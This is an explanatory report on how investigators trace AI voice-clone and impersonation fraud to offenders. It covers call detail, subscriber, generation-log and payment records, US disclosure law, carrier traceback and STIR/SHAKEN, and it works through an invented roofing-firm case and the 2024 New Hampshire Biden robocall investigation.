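# Tracing AI-generated fraud and impersonation to the people behind it: carrier, AI-company and payment records

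## What has to be shown, and who holds the records

AI-enabled impersonation is deception in which an offender uses synthetic speech, images, video or text to pass for someone else. That person may be real, as when an offender uses a voice clone (synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person) to ask an employee for a bank transfer, or invented, such as a fake investment adviser or romantic partner. The FBI began counting AI-related complaints separately in its report on internet crime for 2025, which lists 22,364 of them and losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The bureau acknowledged that the real figures could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That seems likely, since the count covers complaints that mention AI, and victims who never noticed that a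 voice was synthetic have no reason to mention it. Reported US losses to all imposter scams, with or without AI, came to more than $3.5 billion in the same year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026).

Attribution means establishing which person was responsible for a piece of misuse. It needs different evidence from showing that a recording or image is fake, because a fake carries so little trace of its maker. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out that a photograph's file often records the device and the time, and that tiny flaws in the sensor can tie an image to one particular camera. A generated picture doesn't come from a camera, so investigators work mostly from records that companies made mainly to bill customers and keep their services running.

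### Three separate questions

An investigator who starts from a suspicious recording has to find out whether it is fake, which tool and account produced it, and which person is responsible. Progress on one question can be mistaken for progress on the others.

Detectors, which classify audio clips as real or synthetic, can only help establish whether a recording is fake. The best ones now make very few mistakes on test material. In the October 2026 round of one benchmark, two models from Neural Defend each made three errors in 4,524 files, according to the company's *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026). Human listeners do much worse. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game. The players recognised 71.2% of the fake clips and only 64.1% of the genuine ones, while a software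 detector reached 94.5%.

A detector that is highly accurate on a test set can still raise many false alarms when fakes are rare. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine files. If 1% of 10,000 files are synthetic, it flags 90 fakes and 99 real files, so only about 48% of its alarms are correct. A fraud complaint is a better starting point than a random file, because the person whose voice the offender copied can usually say they never made the call, and the detector then adds rather little. It matters more when somebody disowns a recording that may well be genuine.

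Even if the detector is certainly right, the investigator learns only that software produced the voice, and still has no name, no account, and no company to ask. Source tracing, which means inferring from a recording alone which speech-generating system made it, narrows the search. *Anchoring the Unknown* (2026) reports 99.76% accuracy when the true source was among the systems that the software had learned to recognise. When set to accept 95% of clips from familiar systems, the software also mistook about 2% of clips from unfamiliar systems for familiar ones. Those are strong results on a research collection, but *Understanding the strengths and weaknesses of SSL models* (2026) notes that earlier work consistently found source tracing harder as the generating models and their settings became more varied.

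Tracing a clip to an AI product does not identify the person who used it. ElevenLabs' *Safety* page describes a public classifier for checking whether a clip came from the company's own system. ElevenLabs is a voice vendor, a company that sells synthetic or cloned speech online, and it has millions of users. Identifying which of them made the clip requires the vendor's internal records. If the offender ran a freely downloadable model on a home computer, no vendor has such records.

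Tracing a fake to an account does not by itself identify the person responsible. Jia and colleagues stress that people share accounts and thieves take them over, and that whoever publishes a fake may not be the one who generated it. A fraud ring could easily have one member who makes the audio and another who places the calls. They advise stopping at the narrowest level that the evidence supports. If the records lead to an account, the finding is the account, until something else ties a person to it.

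### The records that can lead to an account or a person

Five kinds of record do most of the work.

| Record | Who holds it | What it contains | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call detail record | Each carrier that handled the call, including internet-calling companies | The numbers, the time, the duration, and the companies the call came from and went to | Who was speaking, or what they said. The caller's number may be false |
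| Subscriber record | Any company with account holders: carriers, e-mail and social-media companies, AI companies | Name, address, phone, e-mail, payment method, sign-up and login data | Whether the customer gave a true name, or was the one using the account |
| IP login log | Online services, for logins to their accounts; internet providers, for which customer had which address | The internet address behind each session, with date and time | Who was at the keyboard, or where, if the user went through a relay service |
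| Generation log | AI companies and voice vendors | What an account asked for, when, and what the system produced | What the user did with the result, or anything made with another tool |
| Payment record | Banks, card companies, payment apps, cryptocurrency exchanges | Payer, payee, amount, time, account or card number | Who really controlled the account, or why the money moved |

Each record has a gap, shown in the last column, which investigators fill, where they can, with a record from another source. For example, an IP address is a number that identifies a connection on the internet, but a provider may give the same number to different customers on different days. An e-mail company's log might show a login from a certain address at 14:06 on 3 March, but the company does not know whose connection it was. If the internet provider still has its own log for that minute, it can match the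 address to a customer, and its subscriber record then gives a name and street address. Similarly, the card number in a voice vendor's subscriber record leads to a bank and then to the bank's customer.

Some companies hold several of these. In explaining how it uses personal data, ElevenLabs lists account and contact details, users' inputs and outputs, verification information and location information. A single vendor could therefore supply most of what connects a cloned voice to a customer, if investigators can identify that vendor.

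### Content and account data

The law treats these records differently depending on whether they are content or account data. Content is what people write, say, upload or receive, such as the text of an e-mail, a voicemail, a photograph or a recording of a call. Account data is everything else about the account and its use, such as the customer's name, login times, IP addresses, means of payment and call detail records.

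At an AI company, content means the user's prompts and the replies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, uses this definition in its reports on government requests and classes names and e-mail addresses as non-content. A generation log therefore contains both kinds of data. A record that an account was active at 15:10 is account data, while the sentence the user asked a cloned voice to speak and the resulting audio are content.

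Proving what someone wrote and finding out who they are can require different records. Meta's *Information for law enforcement authorities* tells police that the company cannot hand over readable messages from end-to-end encrypted chats, because only the people in the chat can read them. It can still supply message and call logs and IP data, which may be enough to identify the participants.

Investigators request account data far more often than content. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for account data and 146 for content between January and June 2026. In the previous six months, OpenAI received 224 requests for account data and disclosed data in 146 cases, and it received 75 requests for content and disclosed data in 62. The higher disclosure rate for content may be because a judge has normally reviewed those requests first.

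### Subpoenas, court orders, warrants and preservation requests

In the United States, the main rules are in the Stored Communications Act, part of a 1986 statute on electronic privacy. The Act covers phone carriers, e-mail companies and social-media platforms. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it also covers AI companies and that prompts and replies count as content. OpenAI and Anthropic both cite the Act in their procedures. Investigators must meet a higher legal standard under the Act to get more revealing records.

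A subpoena is a written demand for records. A grand jury can issue one, as can a government agency where a statute gives it that power, usually without a judge's prior approval. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* lists what a subpoena can obtain: name, address, phone connection records, session times and durations, length and type of service, phone number or temporarily assigned network address, and means of payment, including any card or bank account number. This covers most of what the table calls a subscriber record, as well as the basic call and login data. For telemarketing fraud, the government can also use a formal written request, which requires even less than a subpoena but yields only the name, address and place of business of a customer engaged in telemarketing.

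A court order under section 2703(d) of the Act takes more work. Investigators must give a judge "specific and articulable facts" that make it reasonable to think the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. With the order, they can get the rest of the account data. Meta's example is message headers, which would show whom an account wrote to and when.

For content, investigators need a search warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The Act itself requires a warrant only for messages up to 180 days old, and lets investigators obtain some older ones with a subpoena or court order if they notify the customer. In 2010, however, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored e-mail whatever the Act allows, as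 Best Lawyers recounts. Companies have since made that their general rule. Under OpenAI's (2025) policy on government requests, the company accepts a subpoena or court order for account data but requires a warrant or its equivalent for content.

Location data and bank records do not fit neatly on this ladder. Location data is not content, but the Supreme Court treats it as nearly as sensitive. *Carpenter* (2018) held that police conduct a search when they collect days or months of phone-mast records from a carrier. In June 2026 the Court extended the principle to a few hours of location history held by a technology company, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. The Act does not govern bank records, and the Constitution does not require a warrant for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth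 Amendment* (2026) cites a 1976 ruling that bank customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in these records.

Companies can delete records while investigators prepare a subpoena, order or warrant, so the Act lets investigators tell a company to preserve what it has. The company must then keep the records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the investigators renew the request. Investigators don't need a judge for this, but the company only sets a copy aside and doesn't show it to them. A request may come too late if the user has already deleted the data. Meta, for example, keeps no data for police purposes unless it receives the request before the user deletes it.

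To use any of these tools, an investigator needs to know which company to ask and roughly which account to ask about. OpenAI asks for enough information to identify the account "unambiguously", and its guidance for private lawsuits, *Civil user data requests*, warns that a name, IP address or phone number alone may not be enough. OpenAI notifies users before it discloses their data unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional, so investigators who want secrecy may need a court order for that too.

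OpenAI's Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Its policy requires a judicially authorised order under Irish law before it gives Irish police any user data, even just a name and address. Police from other countries generally go through mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain the evidence. Britain is outside that area, so the American company holds British users' records. Britain has an agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, and according to lecture slides from Stanford University, countries with such agreements can send requests for user data directly to the company.

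### One call, four trails

In an invented case, the bookkeeper of a roofing firm in Ohio finds a voicemail on a Friday afternoon, apparently from the owner, who is away. The voice sounds like the owner's, and the screen shows the owner's number. The caller wants $38,500 sent to a new supplier before the weekend and says the bank details are in an e-mail. The bookkeeper finds the details there, sends the money, and learns on Monday that the owner has never heard of the supplier.

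The bookkeeper's carrier has a call detail record of the call. The calling number in it is useless because the offender faked it to show the owner's number, but the record also identifies the company that passed the call on. Investigators can ask that company where it got the call, then ask each earlier company the same question until they reach the carrier whose customer placed it. This procedure is called traceback. They can then subpoena that customer's subscriber record.

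Investigators are lucky to have the voicemail, because there might have been no recording if the bookkeeper had picked up. With the file, they can try to work out which voice vendor's system produced it and ask that vendor to look for the matching entry in its generation log. They can get the account's name, e-mail and card number with a subpoena, but need a warrant for the text that somebody typed for the owner's voice to read.

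The e-mail leads investigators to the company that hosts the sender's account. They can subpoena the company for the sign-up details and login IP addresses. Records obtained with a 2703(d) order may show that the same account e-mailed nine other small firms that week.

The bank that received the $38,500 has the account holder's name on record. The account holder may be a student who answered an advertisement for work "processing payments" and forwarded the money within the hour, minus a commission. Investigators call such a person a money mule, and the mule's account records show where the money went next.

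The case becomes much stronger if the same card paid for both the calling account and the voice subscription, because two unrelated companies then hold records of the same customer. On that Monday, though, the detective is a long way from establishing this. The detective can ask the bookkeeper's carrier and the e-mail company to preserve their records, but can't yet ask a voice vendor, because nobody knows which one was used, or whether one was used at all.

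## Tracing a phone call back through the carriers

In the roofing case, a subpoena for the number on the bookkeeper's screen would return only the name and address of the number's owner, who may not be the caller. Spoofing means making a call display a number that the caller has no right to use. It works because the calling side supplies the displayed number, and carriers long passed it along unchecked. Showing a different number can be legitimate. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, gives the example of a company that wants every outgoing call to show its main line. Federal law therefore forbids a misleading number only when the caller means to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

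A spoofed number can lead investigators to a victim instead of the caller. In April 2026, somebody phoned the police in Wall, New Jersey, to report a serious incident, and caller ID showed the number of a local science museum. About 500 people at a conference there had to leave the building while officers and dogs searched it, according to the FCC's *Notification of Suspected Illegal Traffic* (2026). The call was a hoax, and the police concluded that the caller had spoofed the museum's number.

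Sometimes, though, the number does belong to the caller. Tom Walker, who spent 20 years investigating fraud for AT&T and T-Mobile US, analyzed 1.77 million complaints about unwanted calls. Commsrisk's *Top US Expert Slams FCC for 'Intentionally' Hiding Robocall Crime Statistics* reports that 74% of the complaints listed numbers assigned to 23 companies, which mostly sell internet-calling numbers and control about 19% of the assigned number ranges. If most callers were making numbers up, each company's share of the complaints should roughly match its share of the numbers. Many callers therefore probably rent the numbers they show, in which case the company that supplied the number has a customer on file.

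An investigator can't tell from the screen whether a call came from the number shown, but the phone company that serves the number often can. On 1 May 2026, three employees of Blue-Grace, a logistics firm, got calls on their personal phones that displayed the firm's toll-free number. The caller posed as the firm's IT department and asked for internal e-mails. Blue-Grace wrote to the phone company that serves the number, which replied about an hour later that the calls had not come from its system. They could still have come from any of several thousand other phone companies.

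### A worked traceback

Traceback avoids the problem by following the call's path, which the caller can't edit. Suppose the call to the roofing firm's bookkeeper came in at 14:52 on Friday 6 March and passed through four carriers: an internet-calling company, a wholesaler, a long-distance carrier and the bookkeeper's own mobile carrier. Nobody knows this route yet, and the detective has only the bookkeeper's number, the date and time of the call, and the false number on the screen.

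The trace starts with the mobile carrier, because it certainly handled the call. Its staff search their call detail records for calls to the bookkeeper's number at 14:52 and find one that lasted 41 seconds. The record shows that the call came in over a link from the long-distance carrier. The mobile carrier can't trace the call any further back, because it has no dealings with whoever handled it earlier.

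The long-distance carrier gets the same question. Its systems keep time in UTC, so its staff look for 19:52. The carrier may have handled thousands of calls in that minute, but every carrier on the path recorded the same false number, so the staff can use it to narrow the search. The called number, the false number and the time together identify one entry, which leads to the wholesaler, a company that buys and sells call capacity and has no phone users of its own. The wholesaler does the same search and names the internet-calling company.

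The carrier-by-carrier trace ends at the internet-calling company. Its record shows no earlier carrier because the call came from a customer who had logged in over the internet. That makes the company the originating provider, the first carrier to put the call on the public phone network. It can look up the customer's account, which might be in the name of a cleaning business in Delaware and include an e-mail address, a prepaid card and a list of other calls. It may also close the account, which protects potential victims but alerts the offender to the investigation.

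The detective now has an account and a company to subpoena, but the cleaning business may not exist. The customer may also be a reseller, in which case the detective has to ask it which of its own customers the call came from.

### The Industry Traceback Group

The Industry Traceback Group, which belongs to the phone company trade association USTelecom, runs most call tracing in the United States. The TRACED Act, signed in December 2019 to combat illegal robocalls (calls that play an automated or recorded voice), told the FCC to register a single consortium to trace them. The FCC picked the group on 27 July 2020 and has kept it since, according to the FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2026). The FCC invites competitors every spring. Nobody applied in 2024, and Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance* (2025) reports that nobody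 did in 2025 either.

The group works through an online portal. Its staff enter the call, and the portal e-mails the carrier that delivered it. That carrier enters the name of the company that passed it the call, and the portal repeats the process with that company and each one before it. If a carrier doesn't reply, the portal closes the trace and labels that step "No Response". If a carrier replies that it has no record of the call, the portal labels the step "Not Found".

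Staff at the Industry Traceback Group decide whether to trace a call, so a victim can't order a trace. Under the group's *Policies and Procedures* (2022), they open one only when the information comes from a credible and verifiable source, they judge the call fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and the case merits the group's limited resources. Cases can come from member carriers, makers of call-screening software, law enforcement, and organisations that scammers target or impersonate, though these organisations may have to pay a fee. The detective could ask for a trace as a police officer, and the roofing firm could perhaps ask as a target.

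These limits follow from privacy law. Carriers normally may not share their customers' call records, but the Communications Act makes an exception for protecting users and carriers from fraudulent, abusive or unlawful use of the service. The exception covers tracing a scam call, but not tracing a lawful call to learn, say, who has been phoning a journalist.

Tracing is fast because carriers have a legal duty to respond. Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each carrier on the path, according to the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025). Since May 2021 carriers have had to respond to traceback requests in a timely manner, and since 8 January 2024 they have had to respond within 24 hours. A trace through five carriers would still take five days if each used the full 24 hours. Joshua Bercu, who runs the group, told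 Congress that work which once took months now takes "hours or days" (*Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*). He gave the example of an anonymous threat to a rural high school in West Virginia, where the state police didn't know which carrier to contact. The group found the originating provider and the calling number within hours, which allowed the police to establish that the caller wasn't local and clear the school.

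The group's fullest published breakdown covers 2024, in a letter that the Industry Traceback Group (2025) sent to the FCC.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Traces of live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Carriers that turned up in traces | 699 | 714 |
| Of these, carriers not seen before | 270 | 275 |
| Carriers that left three or more requests unanswered | 94 | 77 |
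| Average number of steps in a trace | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Completed traces after which the caller was warned or cut off | 84% | 69% |
| Subpoenas and similar demands for the group's data | 198 | 330 |

More than 800 of the 5,014 traces in 2024 began with a referral from law enforcement. The 69% covers only completed traces, and a carrier can warn a customer without knowing who the customer is. There are also far fewer traces than scam calls, although one trace of a robocall can represent a campaign of millions of identical calls.

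The group refers cases to the FCC, the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and state attorneys general, and holds a monthly call with them. Agencies can also look up results in the portal themselves, according to *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (Rupy, 2026), by a lawyer who helped develop the group. The group's 2022 rules let staff send a short summary without a subpoena, but require a subpoena or similar legal demand for detailed call records unless someone's life is in danger. In the Blue-Grace case, the FCC both checked the portal and served a subpoena on the group.

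Enforcement after a trace is the weakest part of the system. In 2024 the FCC issued one fine for breaches of the main robocall and spoofing rules, against the man behind the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, and neither the FCC nor the Attorney General collected any such fines. The single fine understates total enforcement, because the FCC also worked with the Justice Department on eight matters, and the Federal Trade Commission and the states bring their own cases. Still, one fine is very few for five thousand traces. In an FCC filing quoted by Commsrisk, Walker faulted the regulator for acting on only a tiny percentage of traces. He counted 49 carriers that received more than five trace requests between April 2023 and December 2024 and ignored at least 85% of them. The FCC had removed 31 of these from its register of carriers, after two years on average, and the other 18 were still in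 good standing.

Commsrisk goes further and questions the group's independence, because phone companies fund USTelecom. It says the group's quarterly reports, which stopped appearing after 2024, had begun to show more illegal calls traced to the big mobile networks. Commsrisk is openly hostile to the FCC and the industry, and the timing alone doesn't prove why the reports stopped. But without the reports, outsiders have a harder time checking which carriers keep turning up in the traces.

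### What a signature on a call proves

Many calls now carry a digital signature that can shorten a trace. The signatures follow two sets of technical standards, together called STIR/SHAKEN, which work on calls that travel by internet protocol.

A carrier needs a certificate before it can sign calls. It first applies for a token from a company called iconectiv, which grants one if the carrier has filed a revenue form with the FCC, holds a company code and appears in the FCC's register of carriers. The carrier then takes the token to one of 11 approved certification authorities, which issues the certificate.

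When a customer places a call, the carrier sends a message ahead to set it up. The carrier adds a header to that message containing the calling number, the carrier's name and signature, and a grade of A, B or C. The grade, called the attestation, is the carrier's statement of what it knows about the customer and the number. The header travels with the call, and the carrier that delivers the call uses a public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the header's contents.

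A carrier that gives a call an A grade asserts that it put the call on the network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number shown. With a B, it asserts the first two but has not established that the customer may use the number. A C means the carrier has no relationship with whoever made the call, which is typical of a gateway provider, the first domestic carrier to receive a call from abroad. Carriers may also give a C when they can't meet the conditions for the other grades.

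In the roofing case, the internet-calling company knows its customer but has no reason to believe that a Delaware cleaning business is allowed to use an Ohio roofer's number, so it should grade the call B. If the header reaches the bookkeeper's carrier intact, the carrier can see which company signed the call, and the group can go straight to that company instead of asking three others first.

The signature reliably identifies only the company that signed the call, because only that company should hold the key. The header doesn't include the customer's name. Even an honest A attestation means only that the carrier knows who its customer is, and that customer could be a reseller or a firm with two hundred employees. If thieves have broken into the firm's phone system, the carrier may give their calls an A in good faith.

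Many of the grades carriers give calls are wrong, and possibly dishonest. The carrier Lingo gave an A to thousands of the fake Biden calls. The FCC's 2026 proposal cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of those calls had an A or a B. A company's figures in the same proposal put the share of illegal calls with an A at 48%. These numbers come from companies and trade groups with a stake in the rules, but both sets of figures indicate that a high grade is poor evidence that a call is genuine.

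For tracing, it matters whether the provider that signed a call also originated it. The signer was the originating provider in 65% of the Industry Traceback Group's 2025 traces, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, which summarises a presentation by the group to FCC staff. In about 1,000 traces, a carrier further down the line had signed with an A or B attestation although it had not originated the call. Some signers weren't on the call's path at all, and a few carriers kept signing after their certificates had been revoked. Investigators can therefore use the signature as a lead, but they still have to trace the call carrier by carrier to confirm it.

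The body that governs the system disciplines carriers and certification authorities lightly. It told the FCC that it had permanently withdrawn a carrier's token on its own initiative only over unpaid fees or missing revenue data, though it has also done so after FCC enforcement actions. FCC staff know of no certification authority that the body has suspended or removed.

### Knowing the carrier upstream

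Traceback depends on every carrier being able to identify the company that handed it a call, and on that company being real. The FCC therefore requires each carrier to take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the companies sending it calls aren't using it to carry a high volume of illegal traffic. Carriers must also file a plan for preventing robocalls in a public register, the Robocall Mitigation Database, and may take calls directly only from companies listed there. The database held 10,872 filings in April 2026.

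A listing in the register proves little by itself. Walker describes one company, Chase Tech, whose contact person in the register was a victim of identity theft. The company had submitted a medical journal article about hysterectomies as its robocall plan. The FCC removed the company from the register nine months after it first appeared as unresponsive in traceback reports.

Illegal calls seem to come mostly from a small number of carriers. ZipDX, a company that runs decoy phone numbers to catch robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. If that holds more widely, the carriers that take calls directly from them could stop much of the traffic by refusing to deal with a few dozen companies. The FCC suspects that some keep accepting the calls because they earn money from them.

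In May 2026 the FCC proposed to spell out the duty. Carriers would have to collect a new upstream company's legal name, real street address, payment details and owners' identity documents, speak to at least one of its principals, check its record with the FCC, and keep watching its calls. The proposal would also drop the words "high volume", so that the duty would cover any illegal call. The paperwork would help with attribution because an investigator whose trace stops at a company that won't answer could ask the next carrier downstream who owns the company and which bank account pays its bills. Rupy, arguing for flexible rules, warned Congress in July 2026 against fixed requirements because fraudsters change methods so quickly. The FCC expects the burden to be bearable because there are far fewer carriers than phone customers. A determined offender could meet many of the demands with a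 stolen identity, but would have to do so again each time a carrier cut the company off.

### Where the chain breaks

The Blue-Grace traces failed in the simplest way. The group traced all three calls, which had come within 42 minutes of one another. Each had entered the country through RGTN USA, a gateway provider with a New York address. RGTN had received them from TheSwissXperts, a Swiss-registered company. TheSwissXperts had received them from GUGUcompany, which didn't answer the group.

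The FCC wrote to RGTN on 24 August, nearly four months after the calls. It called the traffic "apparently illegal" and gave RGTN 14 days to investigate and either block the traffic or explain why it is lawful. The letter is a notice, not a final finding, and doesn't accuse RGTN of making the calls. If RGTN fails to comply, the FCC can eventually order every carrier that RGTN sends calls to to refuse its traffic. That might well stop the calls, but it wouldn't help identify the person who asked for the e-mails.

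Some carriers reply that they can't find the call. The Industry Traceback Group reports that this reply became more common in 2024 and calls it an emerging tactic. Outsiders find the claim hard to disprove because carriers' clocks differ and records expire. Under the group's 2022 rules, data from each trace is kept for at least two years, but members decide how long to keep their own records. In response to the tactic, the group holds responsible the carrier that pointed to the uncooperative company, which at least gives that carrier a reason to choose its business partners better.

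The group has also repeatedly found companies posing as established carriers, sometimes with lookalike web addresses, especially behind calls that impersonated government agencies, utilities and banks. A trace can therefore end at a second false identity. Bercu describes networks of shell companies that send their calls through, drop the company name when somebody notices, and return under another. In 2025, an average of 30 or more companies that were new to the group turned up in traces each month. Most had told the FCC that they were in the United States. Fewer than 10% of traces ended abroad that year, down from about half in 2020. But the group relies on companies to declare their own location, so some of the fall may be a change in what they declare.

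STIR/SHAKEN headers can't cross a link that doesn't use internet protocol, so one older link in the middle of a call's path is enough to remove its signature. The call detail records survive, so the group can still trace the call, but more slowly. TNS (2026), which sells call-screening services, finds that about 85% of the traffic between the seven largest US carriers and other carriers is signed, against around 20% for the rest. The FCC has proposed to forbid carriers from deliberately routing calls over links that drop the header. USTelecom's *Illegal Robocalls and Call-Based Fraud* opposes forcing carriers to spend money on signing for their older networks, which it considers wasteful.

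Two newer methods leave calls traceable but make the result misleading. The first is to break into a business's phone system and call from there. Originating providers blamed a hacked customer in about 7% of the traces completed in 2024. If this is true, the trace leads to another victim, whose system logs are the next evidence to check. The second is the SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards and feeds internet calls into the mobile network as if they came from ordinary phones. To the mobile carrier it looks like thousands of separate subscribers, and each call traces back to a different one. But a SIM box must be within range of a US cell tower and usually needs somebody nearby to look after it. Bercu sees this as an opportunity for the police, because a person inside the country is easier to arrest. In 2024 the group traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes, partly to help police find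 them.

Voice-clone fraud poses a different problem because there may be only one call. Traceback developed around robocalls, which reach so many people that some land on decoy numbers. The robocalls in the FCC's letter to RGTN reached numbers that ZipDX and Verizon keep unassigned for this purpose, and the FCC could listen to recordings. A single call in the cloned voice of a roofing firm's owner won't reach a decoy, so somebody has to notice the fraud, report it, and persuade the group or the police to trace it before the records expire. The group more than doubled its traces of live scam calls in 2024. It has also begun a pilot with several large banks and carriers to trace calls that spoof a bank's number and find other people the same caller may have reached.

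This method doesn't work if the offender calls through a messaging app. The group's rules cover services that connect to the public phone network and use ordinary phone numbers to reach people. An app-to-app call doesn't pass through a chain of carriers that investigators can question in turn, so they have to ask the app's operator for any log of the call.

Even when the original call can't be traced, the offender often leaves a callback number. The group can then do what it calls a trace-forward, asking the carrier that supplied the number for the customer's name, e-mail address and payment information. If that customer is another calling company that forwards the calls, the group asks it for the same details about its own customer. This works well against scams that need the victim to phone in, unlike the roofing fraud, which needed only a bank transfer.

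### Tracing without asking

Much of the delay comes from people at each carrier having to look up records and reply. Adei, Madathil, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Jäger*, designed a system in which carriers record this information in advance. For every call it handles, each participating carrier writes a small record naming the carriers before and after it. It encrypts the record and sends it to a central store under a label computed from the calling number, the called number and the time. To trace a call, a carrier computes the label, then fetches and decrypts the records filed under it. The design lets it do this in a few seconds.

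A store of everyone's call records would attract thieves and tempt governments, so most of the design limits what each party can see. The store's operator has only encrypted records and can't read the phone numbers or learn which carriers do business with each other. A separate traceback authority, possibly the Industry Traceback Group, helps carriers compute the labels without seeing the numbers behind them. Nobody can decrypt a record without the authority's approval for that particular call, so carriers can't browse the records. The authority can't easily search in bulk either, because it needs to know a call's details before it can look for it. Carriers sign their records as anonymous members of a group, which hides how many calls each one handles, but the authority can identify a member that files false records.

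The system also works when only some carriers join. If one stays out, the carriers on either side of it still record its name, so it would gain much less by not answering a trace request or claiming to have lost the call. The system would not have solved the Blue-Grace case. If TheSwissXperts had taken part, the FCC could have had the name GUGUcompany within seconds of the complaint, but the records contain only the carriers on the path. The customer's name would still have to come from GUGUcompany, which doesn't reply to its mail.

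## The New Hampshire robocall, followed from the call to the client

The fake Biden calls of January 2024 show how far investigators can get when every company on the path replies, unlike in the Blue-Grace trace, which ended at a company that didn't. The FCC published the evidence for nearly every step in its orders, so the case is unusually well documented.

On the evening of Sunday 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The message urged them to save their vote for November, falsely implying that they could not vote in both elections. Caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Fortune (2024) names her, but the FCC does not. Sullivan was the treasurer of a political committee that was asking Democrats to write Biden's name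 on their ballots, so the message worked against her own campaign.

A man who had just received the call phoned Sullivan at about 6:17 pm, and she dismissed it. By eight o'clock she had received ten more calls from numbers she didn't know. She called one back and reached a woman who said President Biden had called her. The recording had told people to phone Sullivan's number to stop further calls. At 9:11 the next morning she e-mailed the state attorney general's office.

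### From the traceback to Steve Kramer

The attorney general's election lawyers identified specific calls with help from two call-screening companies, YouMail and Nomorobo, and asked the Industry Traceback Group to trace them. By 31 January, ten days after the calls, the group had responded to a subpoena and identified Lingo Telecom as the originating provider for a number of the calls. Lingo had named its customer as Life Corporation, a Texas company.

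On 6 February the attorney general announced that his office had identified the source of the calls as Life and an individual connected with it. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) adds that investigators were still looking into whether Life had acted for somebody else. The traceback had led to Life, whose equipment placed the calls, and Life was acting for a client.

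On 7 February, 17 days after the calls went out, Life answered a subpoena and gave investigators the client's name. The calls had come from Voice Broadcasting Corporation, which sells recorded-message campaigns and has the same owners as Life. Voice Broadcasting had used Life's equipment to place 9,581 calls for Steve Kramer, a political consultant. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer later told the man who made the recording that nobody could trace the calls because they were spoofed.

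| Date in 2024 | Evidence | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Industry Traceback Group's answer to a subpoena | Lingo put a number of the calls on the public network, and received them from Life |
| 7 February | Life's answer to a subpoena | Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls on Life's equipment, and its client was Kramer |
| 29 February | Recorded interview with Kramer | He wrote the script and chose the false number |
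| 20 March | Kramer's answer to a subpoena | He e-mailed the script to the voice-maker, who e-mailed back the audio |
| 20 March | The voice-maker's answer to a subpoena | Kramer's father paid the voice-maker $150 |
| 27 March | Lingo's answer to a subpoena, with call records | Lingo put 3,978 of the calls on the network and gave every one an A attestation |

Several things made this trace easier than most. Thousands of identical calls had gone out, so some reached phones with screening apps. All the companies were American, and Lingo had served Life for 16 years. Lingo also had a strong reason to cooperate, because on 6 February the FCC told every US carrier that it could refuse Lingo's traffic if Lingo didn't deal with the illegal calls within 48 hours. Most important, Kramer had hired an established company and sent it instructions by e-mail, as an ordinary customer would. If he had opened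 an account with a stolen identity, Life's answer might have led only to the victim of the theft.

### What the e-mails, the payment and the interview added

The traceback and Life's answer gave investigators a client's name. They needed his correspondence to show what he had done, and the FCC could reconstruct the whole weekend from it.

On Friday 19 January Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting to make about 25,000 robocalls on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he e-mailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician sent back two versions of the recording at 10:13, so the fake took no more than 76 minutes to make. The same day Kramer sent Voice Broadcasting a list of phone numbers, in a file whose title described Democratic voters in the 2020 primary, and told the company to start calling at 6:15 pm on Sunday. He sent the audio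 about half an hour later, and on Sunday he sent the number to display as the caller ID. With his permission, Voice Broadcasting added a last sentence telling people to call that number to be removed from the list, which is why that sentence isn't in Biden's voice. The last call went out at 7:12 pm.

Together these e-mails connect one man to the script, the voice, the list of targets and the false caller ID, which no call detail record could have done.

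The messages are also content, which investigators normally need a warrant to get from an e-mail company. Here they instead subpoenaed the people and firms that had written and received the messages. The Stored Communications Act doesn't protect correspondents from having to produce their own messages. But correspondents can delete them, and the magician said that Kramer had asked him to delete their e-mails. This made no difference, because Kramer himself handed over the exchange about the script and audio, and Life had the instructions to Voice Broadcasting. A more careful offender might have deleted everything before the subpoena came, leaving the e-mail companies as the only source.

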